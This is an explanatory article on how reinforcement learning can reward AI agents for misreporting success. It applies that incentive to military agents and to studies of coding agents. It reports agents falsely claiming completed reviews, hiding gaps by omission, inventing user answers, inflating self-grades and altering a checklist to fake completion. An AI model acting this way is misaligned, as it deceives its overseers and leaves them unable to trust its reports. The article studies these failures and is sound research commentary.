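# Training military AI agents on mission success and the incentive to misreport

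## How reinforcement learning can reward a false report

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its training sets the probability of each possible next token. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run a search, edit a file or send a command, then read the result and choose its next step. It usually finishes with a message to whoever set the task, which may be the only account of the work that a supervisor has if they have no time to follow every step. Developers adapt a general-purpose model to a particular kind of work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on tasks or texts from that work. An armed force could fine-tune an agent on mission completion, unit readiness or target metrics. Whether the agent would then report accurately or just favorably depends largely on what that training rewards.

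In reinforcement learning, the kind of fine-tuning discussed here, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more probable. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. An outcome reward is a single score for the end result, with no separate scores for the steps.

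### The true outcome, the report and the reward

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. We can label the true outcome y, with y = 1 if the reservation exists and y = 0 if it does not. The agent can write the same report in either case.

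Developers can tie the reward to y. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave responses to mathematics problems a reward of 1 if they contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The same approach works for agents when the grader can inspect the environment. Anthropic cites WebArena, a set of browser tasks whose graders query the back end to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page would not prove it.

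A reward computed from the agent's report depends only on what the agent says about the outcome. For example, the reward might depend on whether the closing message contains the word "booked", or on how many tasks the agent has marked complete.

Often neither arrangement applies, and a person or model reads the report and judges whether the task succeeded. The reward then tracks y only as well as the grader can tell success from failure, and it can also depend on how confident, detailed and polished the writing is. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

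The type of grader does not determine which of these rewards is used. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and objective, but the script that looks for "booked" is also a code-based grader. A model that queries the reservation database measures y more closely than a program that reads only the last message. Even a reward based on y depends on someone's test of success, and that test can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result.

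In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) compared rewarding the outcome with rewarding the report under otherwise similar conditions. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In the control condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the external score still set the reward. In the third, the self-grade was the reward, and the expected result is that the model learns to give itself the top grade. If that grade always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some amount r below 1, the model gains at least 1 − r by choosing the top grade, whatever the quality of its answer.

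On summaries, the reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the external score was the reward, Llama's accuracy reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. Accuracy here means ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Even good summaries score well below 1 on ROUGE, so part of both gaps probably comes from the scale. The scale less easily explains the difference between the gaps, because the two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade set the reward. Inflation was much smaller where right and wrong were clearer, at about 0.20 for film reviews under self-grading. Models that inflated their grades did not always abandon the task, as Mistral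 kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

### The GRPO advantage and eight rollouts

Much of the research on how training changes a model's reports uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to teams of agents, describes the basic step: the model produces several rollouts from the same task instruction, each rollout receives one final reward, and the algorithm compares the rewards within the group. In its simple form the comparison is a subtraction:

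advantage of a rollout = its reward − the average reward of its group

A positive advantage makes the rollout's behavior more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts of one task, three succeed and say so, one fails but claims success, and four fail and admit it. If the reward is 1 for any claim of success and 0 for an admission of failure, four rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the group average is 0.5.

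| Rollouts | True outcome y | Report | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Success | 1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Success | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | Failure | 0 | −0.5 |

Training reinforces the false claim exactly as much as the three true ones, and it makes all four admissions less likely. Of the eight rollouts, only the one with the false claim would earn a different reward if the reward were based on y. A developer who saw the average reward rise could not tell whether the agent was getting better at the task or claiming success more often when it had failed.

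GRPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so it does not isolate the sentence that earned the reward. In the rollout with the false claim, the +0.5 therefore also strengthens the steps that led to failure. In the four admissions, the −0.5 weakens both the honest sentence and the unsuccessful work before it.

Later in training, once seven of eight rollouts claim success, the average reward is 0.875, so each claim gets an advantage of +0.125 and the one remaining admission gets −0.875. When all eight claim success, every advantage is zero and training stops reinforcing the claims, but by then the group contains no admission that a changed reward could strengthen. Some training recipes include a penalty for departing from the original model, which would counter this drift. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, arguing that a rule-based check of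 the answer does not become unreliable as the model changes. That argument applies when the rule checks y, but not when it checks only the agent's claim.

The original form of GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the four-against-four group the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1, with their signs unchanged. The division has a larger effect in lopsided groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. For the lone admission above, the penalty grows from −0.875 to about −2.65. Liu and colleagues removed the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, a reason unrelated to honesty. Under a reward for claimed success, the division would increase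 the penalty for admitting failure most when few admissions remain in a group.

### Misreporting without intent, and honest error

This arithmetic does not depend on what the model knows or wants. The algorithm raises the probability of text that preceded a high reward, so a model can learn to end with a claim of success in the same way that it learns polite phrasing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or representing reward at all. They reserve the term reward-seeking for behavior that changes with what the model believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then compare the copies' behavior. A fixed habit of claiming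 success would appear in both copies. Højmark and colleagues did find reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, so it is a real possibility, but the false claim in the table can arise without it.

A misreport is a report more favorable than the evidence available to the agent supports. This definition is more useful than one based on intent, which is hard to establish and unnecessary to the mechanism. If the booking tool returns an error and the agent tells the traveler that the flight is booked, the report is a misreport. It is also a false success, Advani's term for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. If the agent instead writes a pleasant summary of the itinerary and leaves out the failed booking, it misreports by omission. It has said nothing false about the booking, but the traveler will probably assume the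 flight is booked.

A false success can also be an honest error. The tool may return a confirmation number and then lose the reservation through a fault of its own. The agent's claim is false, because y = 0, but everything the agent had seen supported it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by comparing an agent's final response with the record of its own tool calls. It sorts incomplete work into explicit overclaims, omissions and admissions, without inferring intent. In its terms, the agent that received the confirmation number has not overclaimed.

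An outcome reward cannot distinguish an honest error from a misreport. It scores both as failures if it is based on y, and both as successes if it is based on claimed success. Rewarding claimed success also gives an agent a reason not to check its work, since an agent that never queries the database after booking will find fewer failures to admit.

### Two routes to less accurate reports

Training could make reports less accurate because the report itself earns reward, as in the table. This is a form of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early case involving something close to a report. Researchers trained models in a series of environments that each left an opening to cheat, and models that had learned to flatter users later altered a checklist to make unfinished tasks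 appear complete. Anthropic stressed that the setup was artificial, since the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behavior and told the models they were in training. The experiment shows that the behavior can arise but provides little evidence of how often it would in ordinary training.

The incentive to misreport is less obvious when the grader is meant to reward success but judges it by appearances. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such a grader may score a report that discloses partial work below one that claims completeness, in which case training would penalize disclosure. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful, but they did not test this themselves. They note that giving one final reward to a whole rollout does not inherently favor overclaiming, and could plausibly do so only where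 reports that look successful earn reward despite incomplete work. The strength of the incentive also depends on how the reward for a false report compares with the reward for an honest admission, which *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) expresses as a payoff condition for bluffing.

Training can also change how an agent reports without rewarding the report itself. A reward computed only from y does not depend on how the agent describes a failure, so the agent's reporting habits are free to change. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement, using GRPO with a reward for task success and none for failure disclosure, which means admitting that the attempt failed rather than staying silent or falsely claiming success. The rollout's advantage still applies to every token, including those in the report, so training can alter the report by accident.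 Africa and Ting's models are in a similar position when the external score sets the reward. Their self-grades did not affect the reward, but the updates covered the tokens of both the grade and the answer.

Smyth and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could learn only to claim that tasks are complete, yet look the same in training as one that has learned to complete them. This could happen if the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, because doing the work and claiming to have done it would then earn the same reward. The difference would show only when the model is given a task that is hard to do but still easy to report as done.

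A developer could try to tell these routes apart by training the same agent several times. If claims of success earn reward, reports should shift toward such claims in run after run. The direction is less certain when the reward depends only on y, and agents from two runs could reach the same skill at the task but differ considerably in how often they admit failure.

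## What defense agents do and which military metrics could train them

The developer of a booking agent can check whether a reservation exists by querying the reservation database. Military work offers fewer records that allow such a direct check. Many of the records developers could use to score an agent are reports written by the people whose work they describe, and agents have begun to draft some of them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has published a fair amount about what its agents do but much less about their training.

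### Agents that inform commanders and draft reports

The Department of War listed Agent Network among the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" of its AI strategy in January 2026 and launched it that June. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk reported that the network's first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles.

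An agent in this role can misreport without claiming that a strike succeeded. Suppose imagery shows vehicles gathering at a building, and the agent presents the building to a commander as a command post. The commander still makes the decision, but bases it on a summary that supports a strike more strongly than the evidence does. A person who receives options within seconds will rarely have time to review the intelligence behind each one. The department promises testing and operational evaluation of the network, but its release does not name the measures.

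Current systems may not yet be able to do all of this work. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, praised automated target recognition at a conference in November 2026. Damchik also said that automated analysis, the step from recognizing an object to judging what it means, "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community.

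Other agents write routine reports. A spot report is a short account of an event that someone near the scene sends up the chain of command. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described a Spot Report Agent that his team built with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military for the White House task force on the FIFA World Cup. MeriTalk reports that the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but gives no figure for the reports' accuracy. In July a Navy officer in Hawaii used the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, to build an agent that writes the Weekly Action Report. Vesti.bg's *Гаф или реална заплаха*, a Bulgarian article relaying Newsweek, describes the report as a standard document summarizing the week's achievements. Such a summary leaves out failures, so a reader who takes it for a full account of the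 week could be misled even if every line is true.

Building these two agents did not necessarily involve any training. Williams reported in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that Pentagon staff have created more than 100,000 agents with low-code tools on unclassified networks. Someone who builds an agent this way usually gives an existing model written instructions and access to some files, without changing the model itself. An incentive to misreport could still come from the developer's earlier training of the model. A military metric would add to that incentive only if someone trained the model further with the metric as the reward.

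### What is public about their training

Army Cyber Command has given one of the more detailed public accounts. Its Task Force Lexington, which began in April 2026, builds agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the task force trained the agents and then had them carry out operations in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the agents have since moved onto the Army's part of the defense network, where human operators check and retrain them. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank adds that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily and that the command plans to expand the agents' autonomy gradually.

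Eubank did not explain what retraining involves. It could mean reinforcement learning, further training on corrected examples, or only new instructions. If the operators' verdicts serve as a reward, it matters whether the operators inspect the network itself or only read the agent's summary of its work.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a Pentagon plan to have companies such as OpenAI or xAI train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Until then, models on classified networks could read classified material but not learn from it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training data would include material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, and a trial on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, would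 come first. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that "military-tuned" models were in use by September, but does not specify what the tuning involved.

A developer can train a model without a reward by having it predict the text of past battlefield assessments. The model will pick up their vocabulary and habits of judgment, including any optimism. Training involves a reward when the developer has the model write its own assessments and scores them.

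The department's contracts with AI companies describe its aims more than its methods. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Almost any reward would fit aims this broad. The quotation comes from documents that a lawsuit forced the government to release, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes as often heavily redacted.

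*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that comes closer to a measurable target, a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to it, although a government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the final version and then withdrew the confirmation. A low refusal rate shows that an agent is willing to attempt tasks, but not that it reports the results honestly. If an evaluator counted "I could not complete this" as a refusal, training that lowered the rate would also discourage the agent from disclosing failure.

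None of these accounts describes a reward used to train a defense agent, so the danger arises only if someone fine-tunes an agent by reinforcement learning with a reward taken from a military metric. Mission completion, readiness ratings and target metrics are plausible candidates because armed forces already collect them. The claims below about each metric are inferred from how the military makes its records, not from experiments with defense agents.

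### Mission completion

The unit that carries out a mission normally writes the first record of how it went. Aircrews, for example, report after they land, and intelligence staff compare their accounts with video and other evidence. An agent would probably also write the first account of its own task, in its closing message or by changing the task's status in a database.

A grader can check the results of some missions immediately. If an agent's task is to disconnect an infected computer from an Army network, a program can query the network within seconds to see whether it worked. But the commander usually wants to get rid of the intruder, who may have moved to another machine, and defenders might not discover that for weeks, if ever. A reward for disconnecting the computer measures a real result, but an agent that reports "intruder removed" based only on that result is claiming more than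 its evidence supports.

Success rates on a live network have the same difficulty. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said that the service's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent. The Vanguard USA's account does not give the basis for the figure. Nobody can directly count undetected intrusions, so a detection rate requires either attacks planted by testers or an estimate of how many intrusions were missed. Pugh also described plans for automated purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to test a network. Because the testers know which attacks they launched, these exercises could provide the true outcomes that are missing from ordinary operations.

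Offensive operations can make checking much harder. According to documents obtained by The Intercept, an Army program called ECHOTRIBBLE seeks agents that would enter an adversary's network, disable or delete their targets, and then erase themselves. The agents would also report back as little as possible and hide any transmissions they make (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the program has produced a working tool.

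Suppose such an agent sent a short message claiming success and then deleted itself. The Army could not query the adversary's computer to check the claim, and the agent's log would be gone. Other intelligence might show that the target had stopped working, but a computer that has crashed for an hour can look the same from outside as one that will never restart. The word "neutralized" would not distinguish the two, because the program's definition covers both temporary and permanent disabling. Secrecy is a good operational reason for short messages and self-deletion, but together these features could leave the agent's message as nearly the only record available for calculating a reward.

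A reporting agent completes its mission by producing a report. A developer could accurately measure whether the Spot Report Agent filled in every field and how many seconds it took, but neither measure depends on whether the event happened as described. If an agent rewarded for complete forms did not know how many people were present at an incident, it would score higher by entering a plausible number than by writing "unknown".

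### Readiness ratings

A readiness rating is a unit's reported ability to carry out its assigned missions. On the US armed forces' scale, a C-1 unit has the resources and training to undertake its full wartime mission, a C-2 unit most of it, and a C-3 unit many parts of it. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake its mission, although commanders may still send it to do part of the job. A C-5 unit is out of action for planned reasons, such as receiving new equipment.

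The unit produces its own rating at regular intervals and whenever its condition changes substantially. Its staff assess personnel, equipment on hand, the condition of that equipment, and training. Much of this is calculation, such as the percentage of required soldiers who are available, though judging training takes more discretion. The lowest level given to any of these four areas normally becomes the overall level. The commander can raise or lower it and explain why, and the report goes to higher headquarters for review. Commanders also state whether the unit can perform each of its essential tasks, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no".

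A unit at level 1 for personnel, level 2 for equipment on hand, level 3 for equipment condition and level 1 for training has a calculated rating of C-3. Its commander might report C-2 instead, knowing that a shipment of spare parts will arrive in two days. That may well be the more useful rating, because the percentages do not reflect the shipment. Another commander might make the same change because a C-3 would make the unit look bad. If a developer rewarded an agent for matching the commander's rating, the agent would earn the same reward in both cases, and it might have no access to the facts that distinguish them.

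Readiness ratings can be biased in either direction. A commander who wants more money or spare parts has a reason to report a lower rating, and an agent trained to match those ratings would learn to understate readiness. Officers have also inflated readiness reports, and a developer who trained an agent to raise the ratings would reward misreporting only in that direction.

Suppose the developer rewards a maintenance agent whenever a unit's rating rises. The agent could earn the reward honestly by ordering the right parts and scheduling repairs sensibly. But it may also maintain the database that the rating is based on. If 88 of the unit's 100 trucks work and the next level requires 90, the agent could raise the rating by closing the repair orders for two trucks that are still broken.

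An inspector can check the parts of a unit's rating on any day, for example by counting working trucks. The overall rating can take far longer to check. A demanding exercise tests some of what a unit would do in war, but only a deployment tests the rest, and many units will never face the full mission they are rated for. The true overall level, y, may therefore never exist in a form that a grader could use.

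Forecasts of readiness would run into the same problem. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system that combines data on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments to infer which units are likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. According to MeriTalk, Lee was concerned that the system's inference could be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. A developer could train such a system by waiting 60 days and scoring its forecasts, most easily against the ratings that the units had since filed. The system would then learn to predict what commanders report, which may differ from what their units can do.

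### Target metrics and battle damage assessment

"Target metrics" can refer to several counts. The simplest is the number of targets an agent identifies or proposes, along with how quickly it does so. The department promises faster identification in its release on Agent Network, so speed would be a natural measure. The agent itself records these figures. If it were rewarded for the number of targets it proposed, its reward would rise with every doubtful building it described as a target, unless someone checked the proposals and rejected the bad ones.

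A count of targets destroyed appears more objective, but it depends on battle damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike did to its target. Intelligence analysts usually make this estimate, working in phases and answering harder questions in each one. The timings below are rough and vary with the weather, the target and the demand for surveillance.

| Phase | What analysts estimate | Typical evidence | Typical delay |
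|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Whether the weapon hit and what it broke | Crew reports, video from aircraft or drones, first images | Hours |
| Functional damage | Whether the target can still do its job | Further images, intercepted signals, human sources | Days or longer |
| Target system | How much the wider system has lost, such as an air-defense network | All earlier assessments combined with other intelligence | Weeks or longer |

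Suppose video taken after a strike on a radar station shows a collapsed roof, and the radar has stopped transmitting. This evidence supports "hit, and not transmitting at present" but not yet "destroyed", because the crew may have switched off an undamaged set to protect it from another strike. An agent that reports the radar as destroyed at this point has misreported, even if later images confirm that it was.

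Damage assessments also influence whether anyone looks at the target again. Analysts use them to advise commanders on whether to repeat a strike. If analysts believe a radar still works, a commander may order another strike or at least another surveillance flight, and either will produce fresh evidence. Once they conclude it has been destroyed, drones and satellites move on to other targets. An overly favorable assessment is therefore less likely to be corrected.

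This would badly distort a reward that treated every uncontradicted claim as correct. Suppose an agent reports that ten targets were destroyed but is wrong about four, and analysts recheck one target in four. On average, they will find one of the four errors, so the record will show nine successes out of ten when the true figure is six.

The extent of automation determines whether the agent could write the record that later scores it. If Damchik is right about analysis, people still make the judgments in the second and third phases. The first phase is probably the easiest to automate, because recognizing a crater or a burned vehicle in an image resembles the target recognition he praised. The department has not said that Agent Network will assess damage. If a future version did, one agent might propose a target and another, perhaps running on the same model, might judge the result of the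 strike. The first agent's reward would then depend on the second agent's report.

### Simulators and field data

Developers might train agents in simulators instead, because these records are slow and unreliable. A simulator stores the condition of every ship, vehicle and radar, so a grader can read the true outcome as soon as a mission ends. It can also run the same mission thousands of times, which reinforcement learning requires and real operations do not allow.

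The armed forces already use simulators alongside AI. The Marine Corps plans an online tournament, starting in December 2026, in which people will play digital wargames against an AI opponent (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). A language model will also use game data to discuss players' strengths and weaknesses with them. Scale AI is designing planning agents that would run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test possible courses of action (Tadross and Jonker, 2026, *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*). Neither account describes training an agent to report accurately, but simulations like these could support such training.

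The objection is strong when reports concern facts inside the simulation. If the Marine Corps' review tool tells a player that a missile sank an escort ship in the fortieth minute, a grader can check the claim against the game log. Statements about causes are harder to score, although a developer could replay the game with one decision changed and see whether the ship survived. In principle, a grader could score every sentence of a report this way, and also its omissions, because the log includes the events the agent left out.

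A developer with access to the truth may still not use it to grade reports. If the developer rewarded the agent only for winning the wargame, the agent would receive no reward for disclosure, as in the setup that Feng and colleagues studied.

The simulator must also hide its record of the target's condition from the agent and give it only to the grader. An agent that can read the simulator's "destroyed" label will learn to copy it. To learn to report on weak evidence, the agent should receive only what a real unit would have, perhaps a blurred video and a silent radar, while the grader scores its report against the simulator's record. That record is only as realistic as the simulator's rules. If the rules count every direct hit as a kill, an agent can earn full marks by reporting every hit as a kill, and it may continue to do so against hardened shelters that survive direct hits.

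These are reasons for a developer to add field data, which reflect real sensors, real enemies and details that no simulator includes. The battlefield assessments mentioned in the classified-data plan are an example. But a field record contains what someone reported (z), which may differ from the true outcome (y). An agent rewarded for matching z also learns the errors in z.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyber unit handled 100 intrusions and contained 60, but its log lists those 60 and 20 others as contained. If each match with the log earns a reward of 1, an agent that always reports the truth earns 80 and an agent that reproduces the log earns 100. GRPO would favor false reports on the 20 mistaken entries. If six of eight rollouts on one of these entries correctly report that the intruder is still present and two claim containment, the average reward is 0.25, so each false claim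 receives an advantage of +0.75 and each accurate report receives −0.25.

How much of this error an agent could learn depends on whether it follows a pattern. If tired analysts picked the wrong entry at random, equally often in both directions, an agent would still do best by reporting whichever outcome the evidence favored. Errors that all favor the same outcome are more harmful. Suppose that after a day without alarms the intruder is gone in 40 percent of cases, but the log lists 70 percent of those cases as contained. An agent rewarded for the true outcome would do better to report "not contained" after a quiet day, since that is right 60 percent of the time, but an agent rewarded for matching the log would do better to report "contained" every time.

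A developer could train an agent in a simulator first and then tune it on field data, but the second stage could undo reporting habits the agent learned in the first. The Army's cyber agents have similarly moved from a sandbox to the live network. Testers who plant an intrusion in a sandbox know whether the agent removed it. On the live network, the operator who checks the agent's work may not know, so an agent retrained on that operator's verdicts would learn to do whatever persuades the operator.

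## Coding agents that claim reviews they did not finish

A coding agent's reports are easier to check than most military records because the software that runs the agent logs every command and its output. If the agent says it read a file, anyone with the log can see whether it received the file's contents. Smyth and colleagues used such logs to build OverclaimBench, a set of tests that measures how often agents' reports hide unfinished work.

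### Five long reviews

Each of the five tasks asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Two involve code. In one, the agent audits the security of a billing service with 100 files, and in the other it decides whether a payments service with 221 files is ready for release. A third task covers 100 files that configure cloud infrastructure. The last two are checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues did not break any tools or withhold any files. They also kept each collection small enough to fit in the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The proofs, the longest collection, filled about three-quarters of the smallest window among the proprietary models.

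Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. The eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, ran in their developers' command-line programs. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code and infrastructure reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to claim full coverage.

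The test for reading a file is lenient. A file counts as touched if the agent received at least one line that appears in no other file, so a single search result can be enough. For runs that left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files and judged whether the agent claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or did not mention it. Smyth and colleagues repeated this judgment eight times for each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 percent of cases.

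Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8 percent) or did not disclose the gap (27.5 percent). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 misled mostly by omission, leaving the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and making an explicit false claim in only 8. In its incomplete runs, Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything.

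In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. An agent can also mislead with true statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was correct, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the model had not opened 85 of the files. In another run under the same conditions, Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

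These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They chose large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. An agent asked to review two short files would probably do much better.

### Missed defects and subagents

Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five tasks to find out whether the unread files mattered. One was a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off, and another was a backup job that reported success while failing.

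| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. That ratio is only a rough guide because it pools tasks of unequal difficulty. The misses came from unread code rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8 percent when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But when an agent admits a gap, the reader knows that someone still needs to check the remaining files, whereas a false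 claim of full coverage leaves the reader no reason to look.

One possible remedy is to divide the work among subagents, which are further model sessions that do the reading and report back to the main agent. Several of the command-line programs allow this. Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600, using six Claude and GPT models. With subagents, the share of runs that touched every file rose from 43 to 67.5 percent, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7 to 93.8 percent.

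A user would still have received fewer misleading reports with subagents, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 276 of 600 runs without them to 183 of 600 with them. Admissions that a review was incomplete fell by a much larger proportion, from 66 to 12.

Delegation may also leave the main agent knowing less about what has been reviewed. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that it read them all, the main agent may repeat the claim without knowing it is false. Smyth and colleagues counted the main agent's and subagents' reading together, so their results do not show how often the main agent could have known about a gap. They note that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

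### False reports in ordinary use

Similar cases occur outside tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. According to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), Claude reported that all 80 were done, but the user found that it had opened only 11.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a better idea of how common this is. Transluce used a model to check for overselling in 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset of people's work with coding agents. Overselling meant statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence showed. The model flagged some overselling in 34.7 percent of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent.

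Transluce counts a case as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a navigation link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The 1.8 percent rate for severe cases therefore excludes many inaccurate reports, and the 34.7 percent rate for any overselling includes some that would do little harm. Transluce also had a second model generate arguments against each severe verdict, which probably kept the severe rate low. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were only 5.7 percent for any overselling and 0.1 percent for severe cases, so the figures depend heavily on who is using the agents and for what.

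In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and counted episodes of misalignment that became visible because a developer objected to what the agent had done. Smyth and colleagues cite their finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of these episodes. This is a share of episodes, not sessions. If developers objected ten times in 100 sessions, and two of the objections concerned false reports, the share would be 20 percent, but at most two sessions would be affected. Tang and colleagues' method also misses any false report that the developer believed, whereas Transluce's judge could find one by reading the transcript.

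Tang and colleagues found that overall misalignment rates declined over time while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of what remained. That share can rise even if inaccurate self-reports become less common. If the ten objections in the example fell to four, and those about false reports fell from two to one, the share about false reports would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

Some of these false reports come from checking the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, or 69.3 percent of its cases, as overstating task success. The largest group, with 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case the agent's code passed 225 tests, and the agent pushed its changes and wrote "Done". It had pushed them to a branch in the main repository and had not checked that they reached the requested pull request, which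 tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy.

### What the developers report

AI companies have begun to measure the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models. A system card is a developer's description of a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding traffic. A year earlier, Nolan reports, OpenAI acknowledged that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

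OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may still have had an effect, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The benchmark also differs from the training because it includes work the model could have finished. A model may learn to admit that a missing file prevents it from finishing without learning to admit that it stopped after 20 of the 240 files it could have read.

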